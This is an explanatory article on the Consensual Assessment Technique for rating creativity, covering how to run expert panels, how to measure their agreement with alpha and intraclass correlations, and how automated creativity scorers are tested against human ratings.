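# The Consensual Assessment Technique: how reliable expert panels are, what they cost, and how automated creativity judges are tested against them

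## What the Consensual Assessment Technique is

The Consensual Assessment Technique (CAT) is a method for measuring how creative a piece of work is. A researcher gathers a set of products, such as poems, collages or designs, and asks several people who know the field to rate each one for creativity. The judges work alone, without a definition of creativity or a scoring guide, and the average of their ratings is the product's score. The psychologist Teresa Amabile published the technique in 1982. Researchers have since used it in hundreds of studies, and many call it the gold standard of creativity assessment. However, Cseh and Jeffries (2019), in *A scattered CAT*, found that those studies vary considerably in how they carry it out. More recently, researchers have used similar human ratings to test software that scores creative work automatically.

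### The problem of criteria

Amabile began studying creativity as a graduate student at Stanford in the mid-1970s. Amabile and Pillemer (2012), in *Perspectives on the Social Psychology of Creativity*, recall that researchers then treated creativity as a quality some unusual people have and most lack. The best-known studies compared eminent architects, mathematicians and writers with less accomplished peers, and the standard instrument was the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, a pencil-and-paper battery. Amabile wanted to find out whether circumstances, such as a promised reward or the prospect of being graded, make ordinary people's work more or less creative. She needed to run an experiment with two groups and measure how creative each group's work was. Tests that magnify differences between individuals are poorly suited to such an experiment, because those differences are noise when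 comparing groups.

The alternative was to assess the work itself, but psychologists could not agree on how. Amabile (1983), in *The Meaning and Measurement of Creativity*, calls this the criterion problem. Some of her colleagues held that creativity lies in specifiable features of products, people or thought processes. Others held that it lies in how observers respond to a product, and a few thought it could not be defined at all. Many agreed that a creative product is both novel and appropriate to its task. Amabile accepted this as a conceptual definition, but it gives researchers no way to measure how novel a particular collage is, and she doubted that anyone would ever find objective criteria for doing so.

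So she added a second, operational definition, which specifies what a researcher should do. A product is creative "to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree it is creative", and appropriate observers are people familiar with the product's domain. Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011), in *Consensual Assessment*, compare this with judging whether a face is attractive. Observers must be responding to something in the face, and they may largely agree without anyone first writing down the rules.

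The definition replaces the question of what makes a poem creative with the question of whether people who know poetry agree on which poems are creative. Researchers can test for that agreement, and Amabile spent about five years doing so. Jeffries (2012) reports in *Assessment Technique: Why Has It Not Been Used More in Design Creativity Research?* that Amabile's early studies involved 423 students, who produced artistic or verbal work, and 125 judges from universities, schools and working practice. Amabile concluded that the judges agreed well enough for their ratings to serve as a measure of creativity.

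Relying on expert opinion was already an old idea. Hennessey and colleagues trace it to Francis Galton, who by 1870 was choosing eminent writers and scientists from biographical dictionaries, which meant relying on the compilers' opinions as well as his own. In the 1960s, Donald MacKinnon's group at Berkeley had the dean of the university's architecture college and four colleagues list and rate the 40 most creative architects in the United States. Other researchers had judges rate products instead of people. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi (1976) had four groups of judges, two of them expert, rate drawings, with each judge using their own criteria. Sobel and Rothenberg (1980) had two accomplished artists rate sketches in much the same way.

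These last two studies come close to the CAT. But in most earlier work on products, the researcher either gave judges a definition or trained them to agree, which makes their agreement hard to interpret. Many procedures also failed to separate creativity from technical skill or beauty. Amabile contributed an explicit consensual definition of creativity and a fixed procedure to go with it.

### The three stages

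Cseh and Jeffries divide the procedure into collecting products, having judges rate them, and analysing the ratings. A small invented example illustrates each stage.

A researcher asks four people to write a haiku, giving all of them the same first line so that the poems are comparable. Three published poets then rate every haiku for creativity from 1 to 7. They do not talk to one another, each reads the poems in a different random order, and the researcher tells them to compare the four poems with each other. The ratings come back like this:

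| Haiku | Poet 1 | Poet 2 | Poet 3 | Panel mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.0 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4.0 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5.7 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3.7 |

Before using the averages in the last column, the researcher checks whether the poets agree. Poet 3 is generous and Poet 2 is strict, but all three put C first and A last. They differ only on B and D, where Poet 1 prefers B and the other two rate them equally. A reliability statistic summarizes the level of agreement as one number, and the customary minimum is .70. If the poets had ranked the haiku in unrelated orders, the researcher could still have calculated averages, but these would not have been creativity scores under Amabile's definition, which requires agreement.

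Once the judges are shown to agree, the researcher uses the mean of their ratings as each poem's score and can relate the scores to whatever factor is being studied. If two of the writers had expected a prize and two had not, the researcher would compare the average scores of the two pairs. A real study would need many more poems.

### Why a score belongs to its set

Haiku B scored 4.0 when it was rated with three other poems by amateurs. The same three poets might give it a 2 if they rated it among prizewinning haiku. Baer (2008) gives a similar example in *Divergent Thinking Tests Have Problems, But This Is Not the Solution*, where a poem that looks highly creative among pedestrian ones may look ordinary among highly original ones.

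This follows from a deliberate choice to have judges rate each work against the others in the set. Most people who take part in creativity studies are not artists, and Hennessey and colleagues point out that their work would rate very low next to the greatest works in the domain. If nearly everything scored 1, the ratings could not distinguish one group from another. In *Anodal tDCS to Right Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Facilitates Performance*, an experiment on electrical brain stimulation and jazz, expert judges compared the improvised solos with one another rather than with a solo by Miles Davis. A drug trial, *Multimodal creativity assessments following acute and sustained microdosing of lysergic acid diethylamide*, also prepared its judges, 16 art teachers, to use this standard. They first looked at ten randomly chosen paper designs and imagined ranking them, then rated the full collection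 on a scale from "one of the lowest" to "one of the highest".

Scores also depend on who the judges were, and on when and where they judged, because ideas about what is creative in a domain change. Baer concludes that researchers cannot standardise CAT ratings or meaningfully compare ratings that different panels gave to different sets. Silvia, Winterstein and Willse (2008), in *The Madness to Our Method*, thought this too pessimistic. They replied that psychometrics has mature methods for putting different tests on one scale, and cited the Graduate Record Examination, an American admissions test on which two candidates can earn the same score after answering different questions.

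Ratings from two studies can in principle be put on a common scale, but this requires a link between them, such as shared items or shared judges. Suppose both studies included the same ten poems, which averaged 4.5 in the first and 3.0 in the second. The gap of 1.5 estimates how much more harshly the second panel scored in its own setting. A researcher could correct the remaining poems by that amount, assuming the shift was about the same for all of them. Without a link, a 4.0 from one study and a 4.0 from another are not the same measurement. Experiments like Amabile's don't need a link because judges rate both groups' products as one set, but anyone who pools ratings from many studies, for instance to train a scoring model, has to deal with the problem.

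### Where researchers use it

Amabile built the technique for laboratory experiments, with tasks such as making a paper collage in about fifteen minutes, but it is now also used outside them. Amabile and Pillemer mention panels that rated essays, poems and stories teenagers had written outside any experiment, and company experts who rated the work of project teams in a high-tech firm. Hennessey and colleagues describe a study in which schoolteachers in the United States, Saudi Arabia, China and South Korea judged collages and stories by local children, with high agreement in each country. *Random Forest Predicts Human Ratings of Creative Stories* also lists recipes, musical compositions and three-dimensional work in virtual reality made for such assessments.

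The technique has spread unevenly across fields. Jeffries assembled 722 works from 1982 to 2011 that referred to it, but found only 11 papers in the 19 design journals he searched, and only two of those had applied it. This is odd because design schools and professional awards already rely on the opinions of expert judges.

Some studies that are said to use the Consensual Assessment Technique follow little of its method. Studies of creativity at work, for example, commonly rely on a single supervisor who knows the employees and rates them on several questionnaire items. With only one judge, agreement between judges cannot be measured, and Hennessey and colleagues say this breaks a central tenet of the technique.

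### Trained-rater scoring and the alternate uses task

A more consequential confusion involves answers to the alternate uses task, the material on which most automated scoring was developed. In this task, a person has a limited time to think of as many uses as possible for a common object such as a brick or a tyre. The psychologist J. P. Guilford and three colleagues published it in 1960 as a revision of an earlier unusual uses test, according to the copyright notice in Macmillan's *Instructions for Guilford's Alternate Uses Task*. Gilhooly, Fioratou and Anthony (2007) call it a prototypical test of divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different answers where no single one is correct. Each answer is a few words long, such as using a box as a seat cushion, and a large study collects thousands of them.

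One traditional way to score such answers was to count the rare ones. Silvia and colleagues objected that people who give more answers will also give more rare ones, so the count largely measures how many answers someone gave. They noted that in the norms for the verbal Torrance tests, the median correlation between originality and number of responses was .88. In a separate 2008 article, they proposed having people rate the answers instead. The raters were novices who worked from instructions and a definition of creativity, and one version of the score used only each person's best two ideas. Trained-rater scoring of this kind became the usual practice. Luchini, Moosa and colleagues report in *Automated Assessment of Creativity in Multilingual Narratives* that until recently most creativity researchers depended on trained research assistants for their ratings.

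Baer criticized the proposal as a misuse of the CAT, because the technique's authority comes from the judges' expertise and novices have none. He argued that clear instructions will raise agreement, but that this agreement mainly shows the raters can follow directions. In his view, any validity the scores have comes from the psychologist who wrote the guide.

Silvia and colleagues replied, "Our research did not use the consensual assessment technique, obviously." They had cited the CAT as one example of subjective rating but used a different method. They kept the training light because they wanted the raters to stay largely independent. They also asked who would count as an expert in divergent-thinking tasks, since thinking of uses for a brick is not a profession. Baer had no firm answer, but he allowed that the right judges might be psychologists who study divergent thinking, or possibly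 novices after all.

Both sides therefore agreed that rating by novices under instruction is not the CAT, but later papers often ignore the distinction. In *Controlling stimulus ambiguity reduces spurious creative ideation variance in a cyclic adaptation*, four raters scored alternate uses on a five-point scale with a written description of every point, under a rule that a creative answer must be novel or unique and also possible. In *The Effect of Sadness on Visual Artistic Creativity in Non-Artists*, three psychology students judged the drawings after attending 20 hours of training on theories of creativity and practising on examples. Both papers present their method as following the CAT.

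Research on automated scoring shows the same looseness. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (2026) says that human experts traditionally assess the alternate uses task, which is hard to reconcile with what Luchini and colleagues report about research assistants. A strong correlation between a machine's scores and ratings by instructed students is good evidence that the machine can reproduce such students' ratings of very short ideas, but much weaker evidence that it can reproduce a panel of poets' ratings of poems. To evaluate a claim that a system matches the CAT, readers need to know who the judges were, what they had been told and what they were rating.

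Both kinds of rating are slow and expensive, so researchers turned to automation. Domain experts are scarce and busy, and researchers have to recruit, pay and retrain teams of assistants, sometimes to rate thousands of stories. In 2008, Silvia and colleagues wondered whether software could do the rating, and guessed that their peers would be appalled. OCSAI, an online scoring system described in *Introducing multiplex semantic networks as multifaceted representations of creative associative knowledge* (2026), was later trained on about 27,000 human-rated responses to the alternate uses task.

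## How to run a rating panel

Amabile set five rules for a panel, which Hennessey and colleagues restate with their reasons:

1. Judges have experience in the field, and roughly the same amount of it. They need not be accomplished makers, but they must have seen enough such work to have formed their own sense of what is creative.
2. Judges work independently, without training, criteria or discussion.
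3. Judges rate the products against one another.
4. Each judge sees the products in a different random order.
5. When a task is new, judges also rate technical execution and, where it makes sense, aesthetic appeal. The researcher can then check whether the creativity scores measure something different.

These rules leave many decisions to the researcher. Cseh and Jeffries collected examples of how widely practice varies:

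| Decision | Range in published studies | Usual advice |
|---|---|---|
| Points on the rating scale | 3 to 10 | 5 to 7 |
| Judges on the panel | 2 to 134 | 5 to 10 |
| Ratings made by each judge | fewer than 10 to about 3,564 | none |

Some of this variation has a good reason. The panel of 134 was made up of members of the public rating two mobile phones, and the researchers needed enough people to fill four experimental groups. At the other extreme, two judges rated 439 designs by engineering students, and their agreement was .70, the customary minimum. But Cseh and Jeffries also found that researchers seldom justify their choice of scale and do not always report whether they told judges to compare the products with each other. *Impacts of Cognitive Factors on Creativity Quality in Design* found no standard for the number of judges or their experience. It used five product designers, each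 with more than ten years in the field, to rate 71 designs.

### Choosing the task and the products

A suitable task is open-ended, but its instructions make clear what counts as an acceptable response. In an experiment, it should also require little special skill, or differences in skill will hide the effect under study. Amabile's collage task meets these conditions by giving everyone the same card, glue and coloured paper and asking for a design that makes them feel silly. In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008), students had about ten minutes to write a haiku on a science fiction theme. Limits like these make the products easier to compare. If participants still differ greatly in skill, the researcher should measure it beforehand and allow for it in the analysis.

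*A CAT with caveats* (Jeffries, 2015) describes two pilot studies in graphic design that show what can go wrong. In the first, judges had to compare unlike T-shirt designs, some hand-drawn and others made on a computer, and some with text. They reached a Cronbach's alpha of only .56. Alpha, the usual measure of how reliable a panel's average scores are, rises as judges are added. In the second pilot, designers had to convey a word's meaning through its lettering, for instance by stretching the last letter of "saw" into teeth, and alpha was .69.

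Jeffries suspected that both sets were also too uniform. The lettering came from designers' own websites, where few people display weak work, while most of the T-shirts came from beginners. When products are close in quality, small differences in taste decide their order, so agreement falls even if the judges are competent.

For his main study he therefore chose 30 lettering designs and 30 pairs of juxtaposed images, all by the same 30 students. He used course grades for creativity to select five works at each of six levels. This gives judges a fair chance to agree, but the resulting alpha applies to a deliberately varied set. The same judges would probably agree less about an ordinary class's work, so researchers who select products this way should say so in their reports.

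### Products made under different assignments

Amabile's method compares products made in response to the same instructions. *Extension of the Consensual Assessment Technique to Nonparallel Creative Products* (Baer, Kaufman and Gentile, 2004) tested whether judges could still agree when the instructions differed. The study used writing that American eighth-graders, aged about 13 or 14, had chosen as their best work for a national assessment in 1998. Teachers had set the assignments, and within some classrooms the chosen pieces came from as many as 30 different assignments.

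Thirteen judges rated all 103 stories, 103 personal narratives and 102 poems on a six-point scale. Five were writers or editors, four taught creative writing and four were psychologists who study creativity. All had experience reading work by pupils of this age. They received and returned everything by post and did not talk to one another.

| Type of writing | Alpha for 13 judges | Average correlation, three random pairs of judges |
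|---|---|---|
| Stories | .940 | .76 |
| Personal narratives | .957 | .79 |
| Poems | .868 | .66 |

The alphas are higher than most in the literature, which Baer and colleagues attribute to the unusually wide range of ability in a national sample. Because a larger panel raises alpha, they offered the correlations between three of the 78 possible pairs of judges as a more conservative check. Those three pairs probably agreed unusually well, since the alphas imply lower average correlations of about .55 for stories, .63 for narratives and .34 for poems.

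Even with that correction, the panel averages were reliable. Researchers can therefore use existing collections of work, or compare assignments to see which lead pupils to write more creatively. They should be careful about comparing the writers, because a pupil with a duller assignment might have done better with another one.

### Briefing the judges

Judges should see the instructions the makers received, because they cannot tell how inventive a response is without knowing what the task allowed. What they learn about the makers also affects their scores. Beth Hennessey had undergraduates rate collages by children and adults. One group learned the makers' true ages, another received the ages reversed, and a third received no information about age. Both groups that received ages gave higher ratings than the third. Only six of the 33 judges she asked said they had taken age into account.

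A researcher should tell every judge the same thing about the people who made the products, and record what the judges were told. The makers' names should not appear on the products. Baer and McKool (2014), in *The Gold Standard for Assessing Creativity*, compare this to musicians auditioning behind a screen. If a panel is rating student work from the start and end of a course, the judges should not know which is which.

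Well-meaning researchers can easily break the ban on discussion. In *Targeted dream incubation at sleep onset increases post-sleep creative performance*, three trained raters scored stories from 1 to 7, then discussed them until their scores were within two points of each other. The paper describes this as following the Consensual Assessment Technique, but judges' agreement is no longer independent once they have negotiated their scores.

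Training raters or giving them written criteria causes a similar problem, which high reliability does not rule out. Trained psychology students reached a reliability of .92 for creativity in *The Effect of Sadness on Visual Artistic Creativity in Non-Artists*, and raters with a written scale reached .93 in *Controlling stimulus ambiguity reduces spurious creative ideation variance*.

Hennessey and colleagues allow one kind of preparation, which is showing non-expert judges examples that experts have already scored. Dollinger and Shafran did this with 16 drawings, and the non-experts' ratings of a second set then correlated .91 with the experts' ratings. This method reproduces an expert panel's standards, so it still requires an expert panel to score the examples.

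### Separating creativity from technical skill

A polished design can look more creative than a rough sketch of a better idea. Researchers disagree about whether to warn judges of this. Kaufman and colleagues simply asked judges to use their expert sense of which poems were more creative. In an earlier study of children's stories, Baer told judges that creativity probably overlaps with qualities such as grammar and aesthetic appeal, but asked them to rate creativity alone.

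Jeffries tested the two approaches on his 60 student works. His judges were 16 professional graphic designers with an average of 17 years' experience. For each task, eight received instructions adapted from Kaufman and colleagues. The other eight received the same instructions with a new opening, adapted from Baer, that told them to rate only creativity, even though it might overlap with technical execution or appeal.

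| Result | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, lettering designs | .73 | .82 |
| Alpha, image pairs | .75 | .80 |
| Correlation between students' lettering and image scores | .11 | .43 |

Agreement rose on both tasks, but with eight judges in each group, one or two judges could account for the difference. Jeffries calls the gains slight and gives more weight to the last row, which shows the correlation between scores on the two tasks. If the panel is measuring creativity in graphic design, students who do well on one task should tend to do well on the other. Only the scores given after the warning showed a clear relationship. With 30 students, though, the gap between the two correlations could be partly due to chance.

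Jeffries, Zamenopoulos and Green (2017), in *Design Creativity, Technical Execution and Aesthetic Appeal*, repeated the warning aloud. Eight professional designers rated the creativity of 32 lettering designs by novices, students and professionals, with an alpha of .92. They then rated the same designs for technical execution and aesthetic appeal, which correlated .87 and .93 with their creativity scores.

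Jeffries and colleagues argue that judges can isolate creativity if the instruction is clear enough. These correlations give little support for that, because the three sets of scores are nearly interchangeable. The makers' wide range of experience may explain both results. Professionals are likely to outdo novices on all three qualities, which makes the designs easier to rank and also raises the correlations between the scores. The study cannot separate this effect from that of the spoken reminder.

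In other fields, ratings of these qualities are less closely correlated. Baer and McKool report that in one of Amabile's collage studies, creativity correlated .13 with technical goodness and .43 with aesthetic appeal. But Jeffries notes that in another of Amabile's studies, creativity correlated .77 with technical goodness. Because the correlation varies this much between studies, a new task needs the extra ratings.

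Judges should rate creativity first. In the 2017 study, the researcher then removed the scores and reshuffled the works before asking judges to rate the next quality, and varied the order of the two remaining qualities. If creativity and technical execution correlate at around .9, the researcher cannot claim to have measured creativity separately from general quality. The warning takes little effort and did no visible harm in either study, so it is worth including, especially in design.

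### Choosing a scale

Baer and McKool say a rating scale needs at least three points. A short scale is quick to use, but it leaves many products tied. One team cited by Cseh and Jeffries chose three points because its judges had hundreds of ideas for bicycle accessories to rate. A very long scale requires distinctions that judges may not be able to make consistently. Judges can use fractions if the researcher allows it, though Baer and McKool say few do.

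A six-point scale works well with sorting. Baer and colleagues encouraged their judges to divide the writing into piles of low, medium and high creativity, then split the piles to make six levels. Judges could move a piece at any point and reported only their final ratings. Sorting breaks a hard decision into easier ones and keeps judges comparing the pieces with each other.

Kaufman and colleagues also asked judges to put roughly equal numbers of poems at each level. This stops a judge from giving nearly everything a 1, and it reduces differences between strict and generous judges. However, it can force judges to rate products differently when they consider them equally good.

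Judges may not follow the request either. An even spread from 1 to 6 gives an average of 3.5, but the poets in that study averaged 3.09 and the student judges 4.47. The published results also list a highest average of 6.88 among the students' ratings of the poems, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 6, so the data or the table must contain an error. Before combining any ratings, a researcher should check each judge's average, how much of the scale they used, and whether any score falls outside it.

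### Order and number of products

If all judges read the poems in the same order, they might all mark the last few down because they are tired, or underrate a plain poem that follows a brilliant one. Their scores would then match for reasons unrelated to the poems' quality. Giving each judge a different random order prevents this. The researcher can also check whether scores drift up or down during the session.

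Judges should look through the whole set before scoring anything, since they cannot rate the first product against others they have not seen. Jeffries showed his designers all the works on a laptop, then gave them small laminated cards to arrange on a sheet marked with the rating levels. Judges can sort poems the same way if each poem is on a separate page.

Cseh and Jeffries knew of no study of the technique that had tested how many products a judge can compare. The judges of the eighth-graders' writing handled about 100 pieces of each type and agreed well, which suggests that sets of this size are workable for short texts. The highest number of ratings per judge in the survey was 3,564, from a study in which 297 participants gave about 12 responses each. A judge cannot keep thousands of responses in mind and probably rates each one against a general impression of the set.

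Very small sets give judges too little to compare. For *Expertise in evaluating choreographic creativity*, researchers recruited 850 people online to rate 23 dance solos, but each had to watch only one, chosen at random. Someone who has watched a single solo can only compare it with dances seen elsewhere. Researchers can test whether a set is too long by repeating a few products near the end and checking whether judges give them the same scores.

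### A sample instruction sheet

This sheet is for a panel of poets rating 40 short poems. The researcher would change the details for other products.

> **Rating 40 short poems for creativity**
>
> Adults who are not professional writers wrote these poems in ten minutes, following the instructions on the attached page. Please rate how creative each poem is, using your own judgement as someone who knows poetry. We have no definition for you to follow, and you do not need to give reasons. Rate only creativity, and try to set aside how polished a poem is and how much you enjoyed it. Compare the poems with each other, not with published poetry. First, read them all once, in the order you received them, without scoring any. Then sort them into three piles for low, medium and high creativity, and divide each pile in two to make six levels. Aim for six or seven poems at each level, and move any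 poem you have changed your mind about. Write each poem's level on the score sheet, from 1 for the least creative to 6 for the most creative. The most creative poems in this set should receive a 6, even if you have read far better ones elsewhere. Take breaks whenever you like, but please do not discuss the poems with anyone until we tell you that all the judges have finished. If you recognise a poem or its writer, leave that score blank and let us know.

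If the task is new, judges receive a second sheet for technical execution and a third for aesthetic appeal, but only after they have returned their creativity scores.

### When a panel fails to agree

Experts on a panel can still fail to agree. In *Relationships among creativity indices*, five judges with expertise in haiku and language rated haiku that undergraduates had written on the themes "crocus" and "spring breeze". The judges compared the poems with one another and used a five-point scale to score several qualities, including rhythm, novelty and correctness of format. Agreement between the judges was below .20, and the researchers left the haiku scores out of their analysis.

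The same ratings had produced alphas above .80 for consistency across the different qualities. A judge who likes a poem tends to score it well on everything, so these figures can be high even when the judges disagree. The measure of agreement between judges also counted differences in strictness as disagreement, so the judges may have ranked the poems more similarly than the low figure suggests.

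When agreement is low, the researcher should first check for data-entry errors and for a judge who used the scale backwards. If neither explains it, the most likely causes are those Jeffries found in his pilots, such as products that are too alike in quality or too different in form, or a panel drawn from different parts of the field. Asking the judges to confer and revise their scores would raise the agreement score, but that score would no longer measure independent agreement. A researcher who changes the task or recruits a new panel should also report the first result.

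## How to measure agreement among judges

Several statistics measure how far a panel's judges agree, and the choice among them can change the result a great deal. They differ in whether they describe the reliability of the panel's average rating or of one typical judge's ratings, and in whether they count differences in strictness as disagreement.

An invented example, small enough to check by hand, shows how these statistics relate. Three judges rate five products for creativity on a scale from 1 to 7:

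| Product | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Total | Panel mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 | 3.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 4.33 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 11 | 3.67 |
| *Variance* | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 10.8 | 1.2 |

The variance in the bottom row measures how spread out the numbers in a column are. It is the sum of each number's squared distance from the column's mean, divided by one less than the number of products.

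### Cronbach's alpha

Cronbach's alpha is the conventional statistic in CAT studies, which Cseh and Jeffries put down to its being practical to calculate. The formula is:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − S / T)

Here k is the number of judges, S is the sum of the variances of each judge's scores, and T is the variance of the products' total scores. In the example, S is 2.5 + 1.3 + 0.7 = 4.5 and T is 10.8, so alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 4.5/10.8) = .875.

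The formula works because agreement spreads the totals out. If the judges like the same products, those products get high ratings from everyone and the others get low ones. If the judges' ratings were unrelated, high and low ratings would tend to cancel, T would be about as large as S, and alpha would be close to zero. If all three judges gave identical ratings, T would be three times S and alpha would be exactly 1.

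An alpha of .875 means that if three more judges of the same kind rated the same products, their averages should correlate about .875 with the first panel's. Alpha can also be negative, which is a good reason to check whether a judge used the scale backwards. If Judge 3 had done so, so that 2 became 6 and 4 stayed the same, alpha would fall to −.61.

### One judge and many

Alpha describes the average of this particular number of judges. To compare panels of different sizes, a researcher needs the reliability of a single typical judge, r, which follows from alpha:

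r = α / (k − (k − 1) × α)

For the example, r is .875 / (3 − 2 × .875) = .70. The Spearman-Brown formula then predicts the reliability, R, of the average of any number of similar judges, m:

R = m × r / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With five judges, R would be 5 × .70 / (1 + 4 × .70) = .92. Adding judges raises R because each judge's rating combines a view the panel shares with that judge's own quirks and mistakes. Averaging preserves the shared view, while the quirks and mistakes increasingly cancel out as the panel grows.

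A large panel can therefore have a high alpha even when its members barely agree. If r is only .10, one judge's ratings barely predict another's, but the average of 100 such judges would still have a reliability of .92, the same as the average of five judges with an r of .70. In a similar case, 106 students who rated poems reached an alpha of .94. Cseh and Jeffries report that it fell to .53 when the panel was cut to ten.

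Cseh and Jeffries compare the effect of using more than ten judges to a false positive, in which a study finds a consensus that isn't there. The comparison is only partly right, because the students' average is reliable, and another hundred similar students would produce nearly the same one. But a reliable average doesn't show that individual students agree about which poems are creative, as Amabile's definition requires. Reporting r next to alpha avoids this mistaken inference.

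Researchers can also turn the Spearman-Brown formula around to plan a panel. Multiplying both sides by the denominator gives R + (m − 1) × r × R = m × r. Collecting the terms that contain m gives R × (1 − r) = m × r × (1 − R), and therefore:

m = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))

If r is .70 and the target is .90, m is .90 × .30 / (.70 × .10) = 3.86, so the panel needs four judges. The table gives the number for other cases, always rounded up:

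| Single-judge reliability | Judges for .70 | Judges for .80 | Judges for .90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .10 | 21 | 36 | 81 |
| .20 | 10 | 16 | 36 |
| .30 | 6 | 10 | 21 |
| .40 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| .50 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| .70 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The usually recommended five to ten judges are therefore enough to reach a reliability of .70 or .80 if single-judge reliability is about .30 or higher. Reaching .90 with ten judges requires a single-judge reliability of about .50. The formula assumes that the extra judges resemble the first ones, so adding five novices to a panel of five poets may not raise reliability as predicted.

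A pilot study can estimate r, but it needs enough products. With only five, the 95% confidence interval around the example's .70 runs from about .16 to .96, so reaching a target of .90 could take anywhere from one judge to nearly 50. If 30 products had given the same .70, the interval would be about .53 to .83, and the target would take between two and about eight judges. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) recommends at least 30 varied subjects and at least three raters for any reliability study.

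### Consistency and absolute agreement

Now suppose Judge 2 adds two points to every rating, giving the five products 5, 6, 4, 6 and 7. The three judges' scores for the same product are then very different, but alpha is still .875, because adding a constant to one judge's ratings changes neither their variance nor the variance of the totals.

One judge may score higher than the others throughout. Whether this is a fault depends on what the researcher wants to know. Consistency requires only that judges' ratings rise and fall together, while absolute agreement requires that they give the same product the same score. The intraclass correlation (ICC) has versions for both.

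Every version divides the variance that comes from real differences between products by that variance plus some form of error. ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, split the variance of the ratings into three parts. P is the variance between products, J is the variance between judges in overall strictness, and E is everything else, including individual tastes and careless mistakes. With k judges, the four main forms are:

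| | One judge | Mean of k judges |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | P / (P + E) | P / (P + E/k) |
| Absolute agreement | P / (P + J + E) | P / (P + (J + E)/k) |

Software estimates P, J and E by analysis of variance, using three quantities known as mean squares. The mean square for products is k times the variance of the products' means, which is 3 × 1.2 = 3.6. The mean square for judges is the number of products, n, times the variance of the judges' means. Those means are 3.0, 3.6 and 2.8, which gives 0.87. The mean square for error comes from what remains of each rating after allowing for the product's mean and the judge's mean. Judge 2 gave Product 5 a 5, for instance, when the two means would predict 4.13. Squaring the 15 remainders, adding them and dividing by (n − 1) × (k − 1) = 8 gives 0.45. The three parts follow:

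- P = (mean square for products − mean square for error) / k = (3.6 − 0.45) / 3 = 1.05
- J = (mean square for judges − mean square for error) / n = (0.87 − 0.45) / 5 = 0.08
- E = mean square for error = 0.45

When Judge 2 adds two points, only J changes. It rises from 0.08 to 2.35.

| Statistic | Original ratings | Judge 2 adds two points |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, mean of three judges | .875 | .875 |
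| Consistency, one judge | .70 | .70 |
| Absolute agreement, mean of three judges | .86 | .53 |
| Absolute agreement, one judge | .66 | .27 |

The top row is identical to alpha, and the second row is the single-judge reliability from the Spearman-Brown calculation. Both equalities hold exactly whenever every judge rates every product. A handbook that Cseh and Jeffries cite says that alpha, the Spearman-Brown formula and the ICC tend to produce similar results. That is true of the consistency forms of the ICC, but an ICC of .27 and an alpha of .875 do not measure the same thing.

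In most creativity experiments, consistency is enough. If the same judges rate everything, a generous judge raises all the averages equally, so the ranking of the products and the difference between two groups stay the same. Differences in strictness between judges matter in three situations.

One is a fixed cut-off, such as a competition that accepts every product with an average rating of at least 4. Only Product 4 passes on the original ratings, but after Judge 2's change, Products 2 and 5 also pass. A school that admits pupils to a programme by creativity score has the same problem.

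Judges' strictness also matters when different judges rate different products. A product may then rank higher only because it went to a generous judge. Ten Hove and colleagues show that the consistency ICC in such studies must include part of J as error, and that this part grows as the sets of judges overlap less. If each product had its own three judges, as varied in strictness as those in the altered example, the average ratings would have a reliability of .53 for any purpose.

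Strictness also matters if a researcher tests several judges in a pilot and then has only one of them rate each remaining product. The single-judge form is then the right one, even though the pilot used a panel. With the altered ratings, absolute agreement for one judge is .27, so a single score would be a poor measure of how creative the product was.

Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, suggest calculating both single-judge forms and comparing them. If they are nearly equal, the judges are about equally strict. If consistency is much higher, the judges differ in strictness, and the researcher should report both figures. A formal test for this difference uses the ratio of the mean square for judges to the mean square for error. The ratio is 1.9 for the original ratings, which could easily be chance with so few products. After the change it is 27,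 which is very unlikely to be chance. With hundreds of products, though, even a trivial difference in strictness will be statistically significant, so the size of J is more informative.

Liljequist and colleagues also warn against using the one-way ICC, an older form, when judges differ in strictness. It does not estimate strictness separately, and in the example it would fall from .66 to .09. It suits designs in which each product has its own judges.

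Because the forms differ this much, researchers need to report more than "the ICC was .80." Koo and Li count ten forms and ask researchers to state which one they used, the software, and the confidence interval. Some of the ten differ only in whether the judges represent a wider population ("random") or are the only judges of interest ("fixed"). In Koo and Li's formulas, this choice changes how the ICC is interpreted but not its value. Ten Hove and colleagues argue that raters are almost always a sample of the people who could have done the job, which is certainly true of a panel of poets.

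All these calculations also treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 6 to 7. Researchers disagree about whether that is justified for rating scales. Cseh and Jeffries list alternatives for ranked data, including Kendall's tau, which uses only the order of the scores.

### Typical values and thresholds

Published alphas for the Consensual Assessment Technique (CAT) typically exceed .70 and often reach .90 or higher. Panel size accounts for some of this, which you can see by calculating single-judge reliability from the alphas of several panels. The last row is from *What Makes Children's Responses to Creativity Assessments Difficult to Judge Reliably?* by Dumas, Acar and colleagues, who used trained raters, while the other panels followed the CAT.

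| Products | Judges | Alpha | Single-judge reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eighth-graders' personal narratives | 13 | .957 | .63 |
| Eighth-graders' stories | 13 | .940 | .55 |
| Eighth-graders' poems | 13 | .868 | .34 |
| Lettering by novices, students and professionals | 8 | .92 | .59 |
| Students' lettering, judges warned about technical skill | 8 | .82 | .36 |
| Students' lettering, no warning | 8 | .73 | .25 |
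| Children's short answers | 5 | .844 | .52 |

The 13 judges who rated the eighth-graders' poems had a higher alpha than the five who rated the children's short answers, even though individual judges on the larger panel agreed with each other much less.

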